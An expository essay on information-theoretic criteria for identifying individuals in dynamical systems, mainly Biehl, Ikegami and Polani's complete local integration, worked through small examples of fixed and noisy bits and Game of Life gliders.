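# Identifying individuals in a dynamical system: information-theoretic tests for which variables form one entity

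## The problem and the concepts it needs

A dynamical system is a collection of quantities whose values change over time under a fixed rule. The quantities may be the positions of molecules, the activities of neurons or the colours of squares on a board. People watching such a system usually see things in it, such as a bacterium or a storm. None of these things appears in the rule, which gives only the next value of each quantity.

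The problem is to find a test that identifies which variables in a dynamical system form one entity, using only the system's rule and the probabilities it generates. Researchers in artificial life, theoretical biology and neuroscience have proposed several such tests. The tests give different results, partly because their inventors began with different ideas of what makes a set of variables one entity.

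### Two gliders meet and one leaves

The problem is easiest to see in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have one of a few possible states. At each time step, the same rule sets every cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. John von Neumann used such a grid to prove that a machine could build a copy of itself. The best-known example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which Gardner (1970) presented to general readers in *The Game of Life, Part I* as a solitaire game played with counters on a large board. Each cell is either live or empty and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, an empty cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is empty at the next step.

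The glider, one of the shapes Conway found, is a group of five live cells. After two steps it appears as its mirror image, slightly displaced, and after four it returns to its original orientation, one cell further along the diagonal. No cell has moved, and after twelve steps the glider occupies none of the cells it started on, yet anyone watching the board will say it is the same glider. Gardner speculated that the motion of a real spaceship might also, at the smallest scale, be only a change of state in fixed units of space and time.

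LifeWiki's *Tutorials/General technology*, a guide for Life enthusiasts, shows two collisions between gliders after which exactly one glider leaves, and describes one of the gliders as bouncing back the way it came. This description assumes that the departing glider is one of the original two. One could equally hold that both gliders ended in the collision and that the departing one is new. An observer can know the state of every cell at every step and still have no grounds for preferring either account.

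Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, open with the same puzzle in a simpler automaton, a single row of cells that follows rule 62. Two gliders meet and a third comes out. It may be a new glider, or one of the old ones may have absorbed the other and changed its appearance. To settle this, we have to decide which cells belong together at one moment and which cells at a later moment continue them. Biehl and colleagues point out that without an answer to the second question, it makes no sense to ask whether anything persisted. Philosophers know the difficulty from the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank. The paper uses the collision only as an illustration, because Biehl and colleagues lacked the computing power to apply their test to it.

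### Variables, histories and patterns

A random variable is a quantity with a list of possible values and a probability for each. A fair bit, for instance, is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. To describe an automaton in these terms, one gives every cell a separate variable at every time step, so that a single cell over ten steps counts as ten variables. The same three researchers set this out in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (2016). Their framework is the dynamical Bayesian network: a set of random variables, one for each place and time step, with rules giving each variable's probabilities from variables at the previous step. Once the analyst has also chosen probabilities for the first step, the probability of any complete history follows by multiplication:

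p(history) = p(values at the first step) × the product, over all later variables, of p(value | values at the step before)

The Game of Life is deterministic, so every factor after the first is 0 or 1 and all the uncertainty comes from the starting board. If the analyst fixes one starting board, only one history is possible, and no part of it can make another part more probable. A test based on probabilities therefore needs a range of possible starting boards, and its result may depend on how likely each one is. Biehl and colleagues made all starting boards equally likely in their early experiments on a 4 × 4 Life grid.

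A trajectory is one complete history of the system, giving the value of every variable at every time. A pattern specifies values for only some variables, which can be at any places and times. The idea comes from Randall Beer's studies of the Game of Life, including *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014).

Four cells are enough to show how a pattern differs from a set of variables. Take two places, left and right, and two time steps. The starting values are independent fair bits, and the rule is that each place takes over the value the other place had a step earlier. Only four trajectories are possible, each with probability ¼:

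| Trajectory | Left, step 1 | Right, step 1 | Left, step 2 | Right, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The set of variables containing "left at step 1" and "right at step 2" exists in all four trajectories. The pattern "left is 1 at step 1 and right is 1 at step 2" occurs only in b and d. In b, it is the closest this system comes to a glider, a 1 that crosses from left to right. Each cell can be 0, 1 or left out, so there are 3⁴ − 1 = 80 patterns with at least one cell, but only 15 sets of variables.

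Some sets of trajectories cannot be specified by a pattern. The statement "left and right agree at step 1" is true in trajectories a and d and false in b and c, but no pattern occurs in exactly a and d, because fixing any cell to one value excludes one of them. Biehl and colleagues (2017) prove that such sets exist in every network larger than a single two-valued variable. They still restrict their search to patterns, because a pattern can occur within a single trajectory, as a glider does.

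The last structural notion is the partition, which divides a set of variables into non-overlapping blocks that together cover the set. If the variables have definite values, each block is itself a smaller pattern. Two variables have only two partitions, one keeping them together and one separating them. Four variables have 15, and ten have 115,975. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) gives the general formula and concedes that his test, which checks every partition, is infeasible for large systems without heavy approximation.

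### Measuring how far variables depend on one another

The tests share a small stock of measures from information theory. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, which is 0 for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome gets rarer. Entropy is the average surprise of a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Each value of a fair bit has a surprise of 1 bit, so its entropy is 1 bit. Two independent fair bits have four joint outcomes, each with probability ¼ and a surprise of 2 bits, so their joint entropy is 2 bits.

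Mutual information is the amount that one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

For two independent fair bits, the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If Y is a copy of X, the pair has only two possible outcomes, so its joint entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. In the four-cell system, left at step 1 shares 1 bit with right at step 2 but nothing with left at step 2, even though left is the same place at both steps.

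Conditional mutual information is what X still tells about Y to someone who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(Z) − H(X,Y,Z)

Let Z be a second copy of X, so that all three variables are the same fair bit. X and Y share 1 bit, but given Z they share 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, because Z already determines both. If instead X and Y are independent fair bits and Z is 1 exactly when they differ, X alone gives no information about Y, but X and Z together determine it. The sum is then 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1 bit. Conditioning can therefore create a dependence as well as remove one, which matters when a test defines a boundary by conditioning on it.

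Multi-information extends mutual information to any number of blocks. For a given partition, it is the sum of the entropies of the blocks minus the entropy of the whole, so its value depends on the partition. For example, suppose a system consists of three copies of one fair bit. If each copy is its own block, the multi-information is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. If two of the copies form a single block, it falls to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

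All these quantities are averages over everything that might have happened. Each is a property of the variables, and a glider is not there on average: it crosses a given cell in some histories and misses it in others. Joseph Lizier had worked out how to compute such measures for single outcomes, in order to follow the flow of information through a system. Biehl applied his method to multi-information. For one pattern x and one partition into blocks b, the local value is

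log₂ [ p(x) / Π p(x_b) ]

where Π stands for the product over the blocks. It equals the summed surprise of the parts minus the surprise of the whole, and its average over all values of the variables is the multi-information. The average can never fall below zero, but the local value can. Suppose Y copies a fair bit X correctly three times out of four. The outcome in which both are 1 has probability ⅜, while independence would give it ¼, so its local value is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. The outcome with X at 1 and Y at 0 has probability ⅛, half of what independence would give, and its local value is −1. Matches make up three quarters of the cases and mismatches one quarter, which brings the average to about 0.19 bits. The two variables depend on each other, and yet some of their joint values are less probable than chance would make them.

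For the four cells, the local value distinguishes two patterns that an observer might confuse. A 1 on the left followed by a 1 on the right has probability ½, whereas independence would give ¼, so its local value is 1 bit. A 1 on the left at both steps has probability ¼, as independence would give, so its local value is 0. In this system, the left cell therefore continues on the right at the next step.

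### Why the question comes before any theory of agents

Most definitions of an agent assume a system that is already distinguished from its environment. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) reviewed such definitions and extracted three conditions. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, act as a source of activity in them, and regulate that activity by some norm or goal. They put individuality first because, without an individual, there is no environment for it to act in.

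Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an observer can draw the line between system and environment anywhere. A table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A clock is a harder case because its parts hold one another in place, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on a person who wants to know the time. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. They therefore conclude that an agent has to define its own identity.

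A formal test partly meets this demand, because two analysts who apply it to the same probabilities get the same individuals, whatever either of them finds useful. But it falls well short of self-definition, since a rock might pass. Biehl and colleagues accept this. They plan to find the patterns that represent persistent objects of every kind, including crystals and bacteria, and then identify which of those perceive, act and pursue goals. This order fits poorly with *Defining Agency*, which holds that agents maintain their individuality through what they do, so individuality can't be settled before agency is considered.

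A more practical reason for beginning with individuals is that only a series of movements can reveal a goal, and only if they all belong to the same thing. Biehl therefore treats a consistent way of attributing actions and perceptions over time as a precondition for finding goals. Biehl and colleagues (2017) discuss a related case from the theory of artificial intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence through the rewards that an agent collects from its environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring then dropped the assumption that the environment cannot overwrite the agent's memory. Without it, agent and environment share one memory, the line between them disappears, and it is no longer clear whose reward to count. Orseau and Ring suggested planting a special "heart" pattern and rewarding its survival. Biehl and colleagues consider this too narrow because it treats a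 thing as the same individual only while it does not change.

Four kinds of test are meant to identify which variables form an individual. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani proposed complete local integration, which selects patterns whose parts make one another more probable. David Krakauer and colleagues select sets of variables by the information those variables carry from their past into their future. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi founded, selects the sets of units whose causes and effects are most integrated. Karl Friston places the boundary of an individual at its Markov blanket, a layer of variables that statistically separates the inside from the outside.

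## Complete local integration: a pattern more probable than its parts taken separately

Complete local integration is based on the everyday observation that the parts of a thing seldom appear without the rest of it. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani turned this observation into a condition on probabilities that any pattern in a dynamical Bayesian network either meets or fails.

### Soap bubbles, arms and rocks

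*Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* takes its clearest example, a soap bubble, from Eric Smith. Half a bubble exists only for a split second, while a whole one can last for minutes, so anyone who finds half a bubble can be almost sure that the other half is beside it. The paper applies the same reasoning to the human body. An arm rarely exists without a body attached, so the presence of an arm makes the rest of a body much more probable, but it barely changes the probability of a rock. The paper allows that the effect on the rock may not be exactly zero, since a universe without rocks would probably contain no humans either.

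The argument also works across time. An arm at one moment makes a human body at the next moment much more probable, but makes a rock hardly more probable. The later body is therefore a better candidate than the later rock for a future part of the arm. The researchers treat spatial and temporal connections in one calculation, which commits them to objects that have parts in time as well as in space. Philosophers call this view perdurantism. Its opponents, the endurantists, hold that an object has only spatial parts and endures from one moment to the next.

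In their first paper on the criterion, Biehl and colleagues based their argument on rocks and bacteria instead. Where there is a rock now, there was very probably one a moment ago and will be one a moment later, so each stage of a rock makes the others much more probable. Its spatial parts do this less, because a rock can end anywhere and half a rock is still a rock. Half a bacterium, however, is much rarer than a whole one. They therefore expected living things to be strongly integrated in both space and time, and rocks mainly in time.

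These examples are looser than the formal test they are meant to motivate. An arm makes it likely that some body, in some posture, is nearby, but that covers a vast number of exact arrangements, and a pattern describes only one. For patterns, this exact arm has to raise the probability of this exact body. That is plausible, but it isn't why the everyday examples are convincing.

### From the observation to the formula

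Take a pattern x, choose any part b of it, and call the remainder r. The part makes the remainder more probable if

p(r | b) / p(r) > 1

The conditional probability p(r | b) is p(x) / p(b), so the same condition reads

p(x) / [p(b) × p(r)] > 1

In this form b and r are interchangeable, so if the arm makes the rest of the body three times as probable, the rest of the body also makes the arm three times as probable. The denominator is the probability the pattern would have if b and r were independent, so the ratio is 1 when they are.

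An entity should meet this condition whichever part one chooses. Each choice of b divides the pattern into two blocks, so the smallest ratio over all two-block partitions must exceed 1. The researchers consider the restriction to two blocks arbitrary. A pattern whose probability equals the product of the probabilities of three blocks looks like three separate things that happen to occur together. They therefore take the minimum over all partitions into two or more blocks. They exclude the undivided pattern because its ratio is always 1, so including it would make every pattern fail.

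The last step is to take the logarithm, which gives the measure a unit and connects it with information theory. This changes no result, since a logarithm is positive exactly when the number is greater than 1.

- The specific local integration (SLI) of a pattern x, for a partition π into blocks b, is SLI_π(x) = log₂ [ p(x) / Π p(x_b) ]. This is the local value of multi-information.
- The complete local integration (CLI) of x is the smallest SLI_π(x) over all partitions π into two or more blocks.
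- An ι-entity (iota-entity) is a pattern whose CLI is greater than zero.

By convention, an impossible pattern has an SLI of zero, so it never qualifies. Whether a single variable qualifies is less clear, because it cannot be divided. When proving their main theorem, the researchers say that a single variable cannot be completely locally integrated, but when discussing independent variables, they count single values as ι-entities.

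In the four-cell system, left and right exchange values at every step. A 1 on the left followed by a 1 on the right can be divided in only one way, so its local value of 1 bit is also its CLI, and it is an ι-entity. Trajectory b, in which a 1 crosses to the right while a 0 crosses to the left, has probability ¼. Each crossing has probability ½, and ½ × ½ is also ¼, so dividing the trajectory into its two crossings gives an SLI of zero. The whole trajectory is therefore not an ι-entity, although each crossing is.

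The calculation does not depend on what surrounds the pattern in a particular trajectory, so a pattern that is an ι-entity is one in every trajectory in which it occurs.

The threshold of zero causes a difficulty with the arm and the rock. If an arm makes a rock even slightly more probable, dividing the pair into arm and rock gives a small positive SLI. If every other division also gives a positive value, the arm and the rock together are an ι-entity. The researchers' informal argument relies on the difference between a large effect and a tiny one, but their definition depends only on the sign. Recovering the difference requires comparing CLI values, and the definition sets no level below which a value is too small to matter.

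### Why two blocks are not enough

The researchers give no example of a pattern that passes every two-block division and fails a finer one. One is easy to construct, and the following calculation is an original illustration, with numbers that come from none of their papers. Take three variables, each either 0 or 1, and the pattern in which all three are 1. Let each variable be 1 with probability 0.5, let any two of them both be 1 with probability 0.21, and let all three be 1 with probability 0.115. (The remaining probabilities are then 0.095 for each of the three outcomes with two 1s, 0.195 for each of the three with one, and 0.015 for the outcome with none.)

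Every two-block partition separates one variable from the other two, and the ratio is always

0.115 / (0.5 × 0.21) ≈ 1.095

Each part therefore makes the rest of the pattern about 9.5 per cent more probable. Dividing the pattern into three blocks gives

0.115 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.92

These three variables are all 1 less often than three independent coins would all come up heads. The SLI for the three-block partition is about −0.12 bits, so the pattern is not an ι-entity.

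This follows from a rule that Biehl proves in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. Splitting blocks of a partition further changes the SLI by the sum of those blocks' SLIs. Here, separating one variable from the other two gives 0.13 bits. Splitting the remaining pair adds log₂ (0.21 / 0.25) = −0.25 bits, for a total of −0.12. A finer partition can thus have a lower SLI only if some block is less probable than the product of its parts' probabilities. If a pattern has no such blocks, checking the two-block partitions is enough to find the lowest SLI.

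This problem does not arise with averages, because the multi-information of a block cannot be negative. Splitting blocks therefore never lowers the total, and some two-block partition always has the lowest value. Because the test here concerns single patterns, it must also check finer partitions, which takes much more computation. Ten variables have 115,975 partitions, and only 511 of them have exactly two blocks.

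### Whether every part makes every other part more probable

A pattern can be an ι-entity even if some of its parts make each other less probable, so the researchers' summary of their criterion, that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable, is literally false. In another invented case, each of the three variables is still 1 with probability 0.5, but any two are both 1 with probability 0.24, and all three are 1 with probability 0.13. For the pattern in which all three are 1, the two-block partitions now give log₂(0.13 / 0.12), or about 0.12 bits, and the three-block partition gives log₂(0.13 / 0.125), or about 0.057 bits. The CLI is the smaller value, which is positive, so the pattern is an ι-entity. Yet any two variables would both be 1 with probability 0.25 if they were independent, so at 0.24, one variable being 1 makes each of the others less likely to be 1.

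But any two of these variables are both 1 with probability 0.24, less than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. If one is 1, the probability that a given other one is 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.48. The pattern still passes because two 1s together raise the probability that the third is 1 to about 0.54, which more than offsets the drop. The criterion guarantees only that each part makes *all the rest*, taken together, more probable. Biehl opens his thesis with the same slogan, but he also notes there that a part with negative SLI can belong to a pattern with positive SLI.

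It seems better to correct the slogan than to make it true by tightening the criterion, which would mean requiring any two non-overlapping parts of a pattern to make each other more probable. Consider the earlier example of two independent fair bits and a third variable that is 1 exactly when they differ. The pattern 1, 1, 0 has probability ¼, the probabilities of its parts multiply to ⅛ however it is divided, and its CLI is 1 bit. The stricter criterion would exclude this pattern because any two of the variables are independent, and the connection appears only when all three are taken together. It would also make every fragment of an entity, down to two variables, an entity in its own right.

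### How high and how low SLI can go

A block occurs whenever the whole pattern does, so no block can be rarer than the pattern. If the pattern has probability q and the partition has n blocks, the product of the block probabilities is at least qⁿ, and therefore

SLI_π(x) ≤ (n − 1) × (−log₂ q)

The CLI of a pattern with probability q can never exceed −log₂ q, the pattern's surprise, because CLI is the minimum SLI over all partitions, including those with two blocks. A pattern reaches this bound exactly when none of its blocks ever occurs without the rest. A soap bubble would reach it if its halves never existed separately, even for a split second. Three copies of a fair bit that all show 1 also reach it. Here q is ½, and the SLI is 2 bits for three blocks and 1 bit for two, so the CLI is 1 bit.

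A pattern with probability 1 has a CLI of zero, so something that exists in every possible history cannot be an ι-entity, however its parts affect one another. Rare patterns can reach very high values. Biehl suggests reading the surprise of a pattern as a measure of its size. He also defines a normalised SLI, though he makes no further use of it. It divides the SLI by its upper bound, so it never exceeds 1. The three copies score 1 for every partition. The pattern 1, 1, 0 from the "exactly when they differ" system also has a CLI of 1 bit, but it scores only ½ for two blocks and ¼ for three, because it is rarer and could in principle have been more integrated. Normalising can therefore reorder patterns, but it cannot change which of them are ι-entities, because it divides by a positive number.

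According to *A measure of statistical complexity based on predictive information* (2010), the multi-information of N variables is at most N − 1 times their joint entropy. This follows from averaging the bound on SLI over all patterns, with each variable as its own block, because entropy is average surprise.

In a deterministic system with equally likely starting states, such as the Game of Life on a small board, SLI is a matter of counting. If there are M starting states and a pattern occurs in N(x) of the resulting histories, its probability is N(x) / M, and

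SLI_π(x) = log₂ [ Mⁿ⁻¹ × N(x) / Π N(x_b) ]

A pattern scores high if many histories contain the whole of it and few contain one of its parts without the rest.

To get a low score, the parts must be common and the whole must often just fail to appear. The researchers construct such a case. With probability q the whole pattern occurs, and otherwise exactly one of its n blocks is missing, each block being equally likely to be the missing one. Every block then has probability 1 − (1 − q)/n, and

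SLI_π(x) = log₂ [ q / (1 − (1 − q)/n)ⁿ ]

This is negative for every q between 0 and 1. With two blocks and q = 0.5, both variables equal 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise exactly one of them does. Each equals 1 with probability 0.75, so if they were independent, the pattern in which both equal 1 would have probability 0.5625. Its actual probability is 0.5, so its SLI is about −0.17 bits.

The researchers suspected that no pattern with the same q and n could have a lower SLI, but they could not prove it. A short argument proves it. Whenever the pattern fails to occur, at least one block is missing, so the probabilities of the blocks being missing add up to at least 1 − q. The probabilities of the blocks occurring therefore add up to at most n − (1 − q). Numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are all equal, and the block probabilities in the construction are equal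 shares of n − (1 − q), so no other arrangement can make the product larger or the SLI lower.

They were also unsure what the low end of the scale means. A pattern with independent parts has an SLI of zero, which is somewhere in the middle of the scale, although one would expect it to be the opposite of an integrated pattern. At least in the two-variable case, the meaning of the low end is clear enough. Each variable is certain to be 1 when the other is 0, so the two are substitutes for each other, which makes them a poor candidate for a single thing.

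### The minimum and its alternatives

Biehl borrowed the idea of searching all partitions for the lowest value from the measures of integration that Giulio Tononi and his colleagues had developed for the brain. Nihat Ay calls this the weakest-link approach. Ay also discusses the alternative of averaging over the partitions, possibly with weights. The three researchers object that a pattern with a positive average could still have negative SLI for some partitions.

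Trajectory b of the four-cell system shows how an average can mislead. Its four cells can be divided into two or more blocks in fourteen ways, with a mean SLI of about 1.43 bits. A single crossing has only one division, with an SLI of 1 bit. Two unrelated crossings would therefore count as more of a unit than either one alone if we used an unweighted average. The minimum is zero because the one division that separates the two crossings has an SLI of zero.

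Using only the finest partition, in which every cell is its own block, is worse still, because it gives the trajectory 2 bits. Biehl and colleagues calculated only this value for the early experiments on a 4 × 4 Life grid, so the problem affects those results. A pattern must have a positive value for the finest partition to be an ι-entity, but the two crossings show that a high value does not mean the pattern forms a single whole.

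Taking the minimum has its own weakness, which is that it tends to favour partitions with a few large blocks. *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* (2011) describes this bias for stochastic interaction, a measure of the information that flows between blocks over time, and notes that multi-information has a similar defect. In the extreme case, the undivided system always ties for the lowest value. CLI avoids the worst of this bias by excluding the undivided pattern. The bias also doesn't affect how the sign of the minimum is interpreted, since a negative SLI counts against a pattern however many blocks produce it. But the size of the CLI often reflects a two-block division simply because fewer blocks leave less room for a high score. Biehl's thesis left open whether the minimum or an average suits his measure best.

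### Patterns and the variables that carry them

SLI averages to multi-information, so the two are easy to confuse. *Complexity Measures from Interaction Structures* (2008) describes multi-information as the distance between the actual probabilities and those that independent units would have. The distance is zero only if both sets of probabilities agree on every combination of values. A single ι-entity rules out such agreement, so the variables on which it occurs have positive multi-information under every partition.

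The reverse does not hold for every pattern on those variables. In the example of the imperfect copy of a fair bit, the pattern in which both variables are 1 is an ι-entity, but the patterns in which they differ have negative CLI. The researchers therefore consider multi-information unsuitable for deciding identity, particularly for things that move or exchange their matter.

### SLI as a difference in code length

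SLI also measures a difference in code length. A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to every possible outcome. To keep the average string short, an outcome with probability p gets about −log₂ p bits, so common outcomes have short strings. One can encode a pattern as a whole, using its actual probability, or encode each block separately, as if the blocks were independent. The SLI for a partition is the number of extra bits the separate encoding takes, which Biehl and colleagues called the superfluous length of the codeword. An ι-entity is a pattern that takes fewer bits to encode as a whole than under any partition into separate blocks.

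For the pattern of three 1s with probability 0.13, the joint description takes 2.94 bits. Describing the three variables separately takes 3 bits, and describing them as a pair and a single variable takes 3.06. For the pattern with probability 0.115, the joint description takes 3.12 bits, while three separate descriptions take only 3 bits. The joint code is still the shortest on average over all outcomes. It achieves this by using more bits for some outcomes than another code would, and those outcomes are the patterns with negative SLI.

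*Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* presents its case for the criterion as heuristic. Other measures in information theory are justified by the problems they solve. For example, the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output is the highest rate at which anyone can send messages through it reliably. The researchers know of no such problem for ι-entities, and they acknowledge that without one the whole notion might be an artefact of a mistaken approach. They regard their disintegration theorem, which arrives at the same patterns by dividing up a complete history, as a first step towards finding one.

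## What complete local integration finds in whole histories

A complete history is a pattern that includes every variable, so one can divide it into blocks and calculate SLI for each division. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani looked for ι-entities by finding which divisions of a whole history have the lowest SLI, rather than by testing patterns one at a time.

### Ranking the divisions of a history

The procedure first calculates the SLI of one trajectory for every partition of its variables, including the one that leaves them undivided. Partitions with equal SLI form a level, and the levels, ordered from lowest SLI to highest, make up the disintegration hierarchy. Removing every partition that has a finer one on the same level or a lower one leaves the refinement-free hierarchy.

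In the four-cell system where left and right exchange values, a trajectory has 15 partitions. The undivided trajectory and the partition into two crossings both have an SLI of 0, but the partition into crossings is finer, so the undivided trajectory is eliminated. Four partitions remain: one keeps both crossings whole, two split one crossing into single cells, and one splits both.

The disintegration theorem, the main result of *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, connects the surviving partitions with ι-entities in both directions:

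- Every block of a surviving partition is either a single variable or an ι-entity.
- Every ι-entity that occurs in the trajectory is a block of at least one surviving partition.

The proof uses the rule that splitting a block changes the SLI by that block's own SLI. If π is a partition of the history, and splitting its block b according to ξ produces the finer partition ρ, then

SLI_ρ(history) = SLI_π(history) + SLI_ξ(x_b)

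If a block of several variables in a surviving partition were not an ι-entity, some way of splitting it would have an SLI of zero or less. That split would give a finer partition with the same or lower SLI, so the original partition could not have survived. Conversely, every ι-entity is a block in some surviving partition, such as the one that keeps it whole and makes every other variable its own block. The only way to refine that partition is to split the ι-entity, which raises the SLI.

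The researchers compare their result with a proposal by David Balduzzi, who also looks for the best partition of a whole trajectory in a cellular automaton. They know of no similar link in his proposal between the partition of the whole trajectory and the condition on each block, and they suspect that the link holds in their own work because their measure is simple.

The same equation also implies that every partition made up entirely of ι-entities and single variables survives, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. Refining such a partition always splits at least one ι-entity, which raises the SLI. The surviving partitions are therefore exactly the ways of tiling the history with ι-entities and single variables. The theorem thus supports the criterion less than it first appears to, because being an ι-entity is enough for a pattern to appear in a surviving partition. Any further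 support would have to come from the levels, since they show which tilings have a low SLI.

The researchers motivate the theorem with the intuition that entities are the most independent parts of a history. This intuition applies only to the lowest level, but the theorem covers every level, and the difference is large even in a very small system.

### Two bits that never change

The paper's first worked system consists of two independent fair bits that keep their starting values for three time steps. Its six variables form two rows of three cells, one row for each bit. Only four trajectories are possible, each with probability ¼. The researchers calculated the SLI for all 203 partitions of the six variables and found only five values: 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits.

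A simple counting rule, which the paper does not give, explains these values. Fixing a bit at one step fixes it at every step, so a block within one row has probability ½, however many cells it has. A block with cells from both rows has probability ¼. Each block therefore contributes 1 bit of surprise for every row it touches, while the whole history has a surprise of 2 bits. Subtracting gives

SLI = (pieces of the top row − 1) + (pieces of the bottom row − 1)

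where the pieces of a row are the blocks that contain any of its cells. A row can be in one, two or three pieces, so SLI runs from 0 to 4. Counting the partitions for each value reproduces the numbers that Biehl reports, and it also shows how many survive:

| SLI (bits) | Partitions | Surviving partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 71 | 11 |
| 3 | 78 | 6 |
| 4 | 34 | 1 |

In his thesis, Biehl explained most of the ties within a level by the system's symmetries, since swapping the rows or reordering the steps leaves the probabilities unchanged. But on the 2-bit level he found tied partitions that no symmetry connects. Some cut one row into three pieces, and others cut each row into two. The rule explains these ties, because all of these partitions make two cuts.

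If a block contains cells from both rows, splitting it by row leaves the number of pieces in each row unchanged. The split gives a finer partition with the same SLI, so every partition with such a block is ruled out. Only partitions whose blocks each lie within one row remain. Each row has three cells, which can be partitioned in five ways, so 5 × 5 = 25 partitions remain.

Apart from single cells, only four blocks are possible in each row: the first two steps, the last two, the first and third, and all three. The two rows therefore give eight ι-entities. Dividing any of them into n blocks gives an SLI of n − 1 bits, which is smallest for two blocks, so each has a CLI of 1 bit. All four trajectories have ι-entities on the same eight sets of variables, but the values differ, giving 16 different patterns across the whole system.

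No ι-entity spans both bits, because the bits are independent. Dividing a pattern that spans them between the rows gives an SLI of exactly zero, as with the two crossings in the four-cell system. The same argument rules out an ι-entity spanning any two independent processes, as one would expect of the criterion.

The lowest level has one surviving partition, made up of the two complete rows. Most people would probably say the system contains these two rows. The other six ι-entities appear only on higher levels, so the intuition about the most independent parts supports only two of the eight.

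### The same bits with noise

In the second system, the two bits are subject to occasional disturbances. At each step, the pair keeps its joint state with probability 0.97 and moves to each of the three other joint states with probability ε = 0.01. All 64 trajectories are now possible, and they fall into three classes:

| Changes of joint state | Trajectories | Probability of each | Probability of the class |
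|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.235225 | 0.9409 |
| One | 24 | 0.002425 | 0.0582 |
| Two | 36 | 0.000025 | 0.0009 |

In a history without changes, all eight original ι-entities remain, only slightly weaker than before. A bit is 0 at two neighbouring steps with probability 0.49, while independence would give 0.25. The CLI of this pair is therefore log₂ 1.96, or 0.971 bits, the highest in the system. The pair that skips the middle step has the lowest CLI of the eight, about 0.942 bits.

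Other histories have only some of the eight. If only the top bit flips, between the second and third steps, five remain: all four in the bottom row and the one formed by the first two cells of the top row. A 0 followed by a 1 in the same row has a probability of 0.01, which gives an SLI of −4.64 bits. No ι-entity in this system contains the same bit in both of its states, because a flip makes a pattern so improbable that dividing it by time step always gives a negative SLI.

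The noise also creates new ι-entities that include both rows, because it acts on the joint state and so makes the bits dependent. Each bit flips with probability 0.02. If the bits flipped independently, both would keep their values over a step with probability 0.98² = 0.9604, but they do so with probability 0.97. A pattern in which both keep their values over one step therefore has a CLI of log₂(0.97 / 0.9604), or about 0.014 bits. An unchanged history contains 14 such patterns, with values between 0.014 and 0.029 bits. The original eight ι-entities have CLI values more than thirty times as high.

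One of the new patterns contains the bottom bit at step 1, the top bit at step 2 and both bits at step 3. Biehl gives it as an example of an entity that changes which variables it occupies, but nothing passes from the bottom row to the top. The pattern combines two separate matches, one between the bottom bit's values at steps 1 and 3 and one between the top bit's values at steps 2 and 3. The two matches occur together slightly more often than by chance.

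The largest new pattern is the entire unchanged history, all six variables together. Its weakest division separates the two rows and gives 0.029 bits, so the whole history is a single ι-entity. It also means that the only partition on the lowest level is the undivided one. In general, the CLI of this history is

2 × log₂ [ (1 − 3ε) / (1 − 2ε)² ]

for small ε, and this is positive however small ε is, as long as it is not zero. Without noise, the lowest level shows two separate bits. If the pair moves to each other state once in a million steps, it shows one object. This is the difficulty of the arm and the rock again, now with numbers.

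The paper examines a history with two changes, and no partition of it has a positive SLI. The undivided history always has an SLI of zero, so here it is on the highest level instead of the lowest.

### Fragments, overlaps and parts within parts

Even the constant bits have overlapping ι-entities. In a three-cell row, the first two cells form one ι-entity and the last two form another, and the two share only the middle cell. The whole row is also an ι-entity. The first and third cells form one too, without the cell between them. Biehl found pairs with this gap counter-intuitive because they seem to describe a thing that disappears for a step and then comes back. He wondered whether they were a side effect of using such small systems.

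CLI reaches its upper bound when no part of a pattern ever occurs without the rest. Every part then has the same probability as the whole, so any fragment with at least two variables has the same CLI as the whole pattern. Such a pattern with n variables therefore contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 ι-entities, including itself. A bit that never changes gives four ι-entities over three steps and 1,013 over ten, of which 968 have gaps in time.

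This is awkward for the soap bubble example, which motivated the criterion. If half a bubble never existed without the other half, the half would also be an ι-entity, exactly as integrated as the whole bubble.

Noise does not remove these fragments. In the second system, a bit has the same value 100 steps later with probability 0.508, just above chance. When the two values are equal, they form an ι-entity with a CLI of about 0.024 bits, whatever the bit did in between. If a bit flips and then flips back, its values before and after form an ι-entity with a much higher CLI, 0.942 bits. The flipped cell between them belongs to no ι-entity of more than one variable.

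The researchers suggest that ι-entities inside larger ι-entities might one day represent multicellular organisms, since animals are entities made of cells, which are entities too. They add that their examples are far too simple to support any such concrete interpretation. The nesting in these examples also differs from that in animals. In the constant bits, any selection of two or more steps from a row is an ι-entity, whereas a cell is a particular part of an animal with its own boundary, and an arbitrary half of an animal is not an organism.

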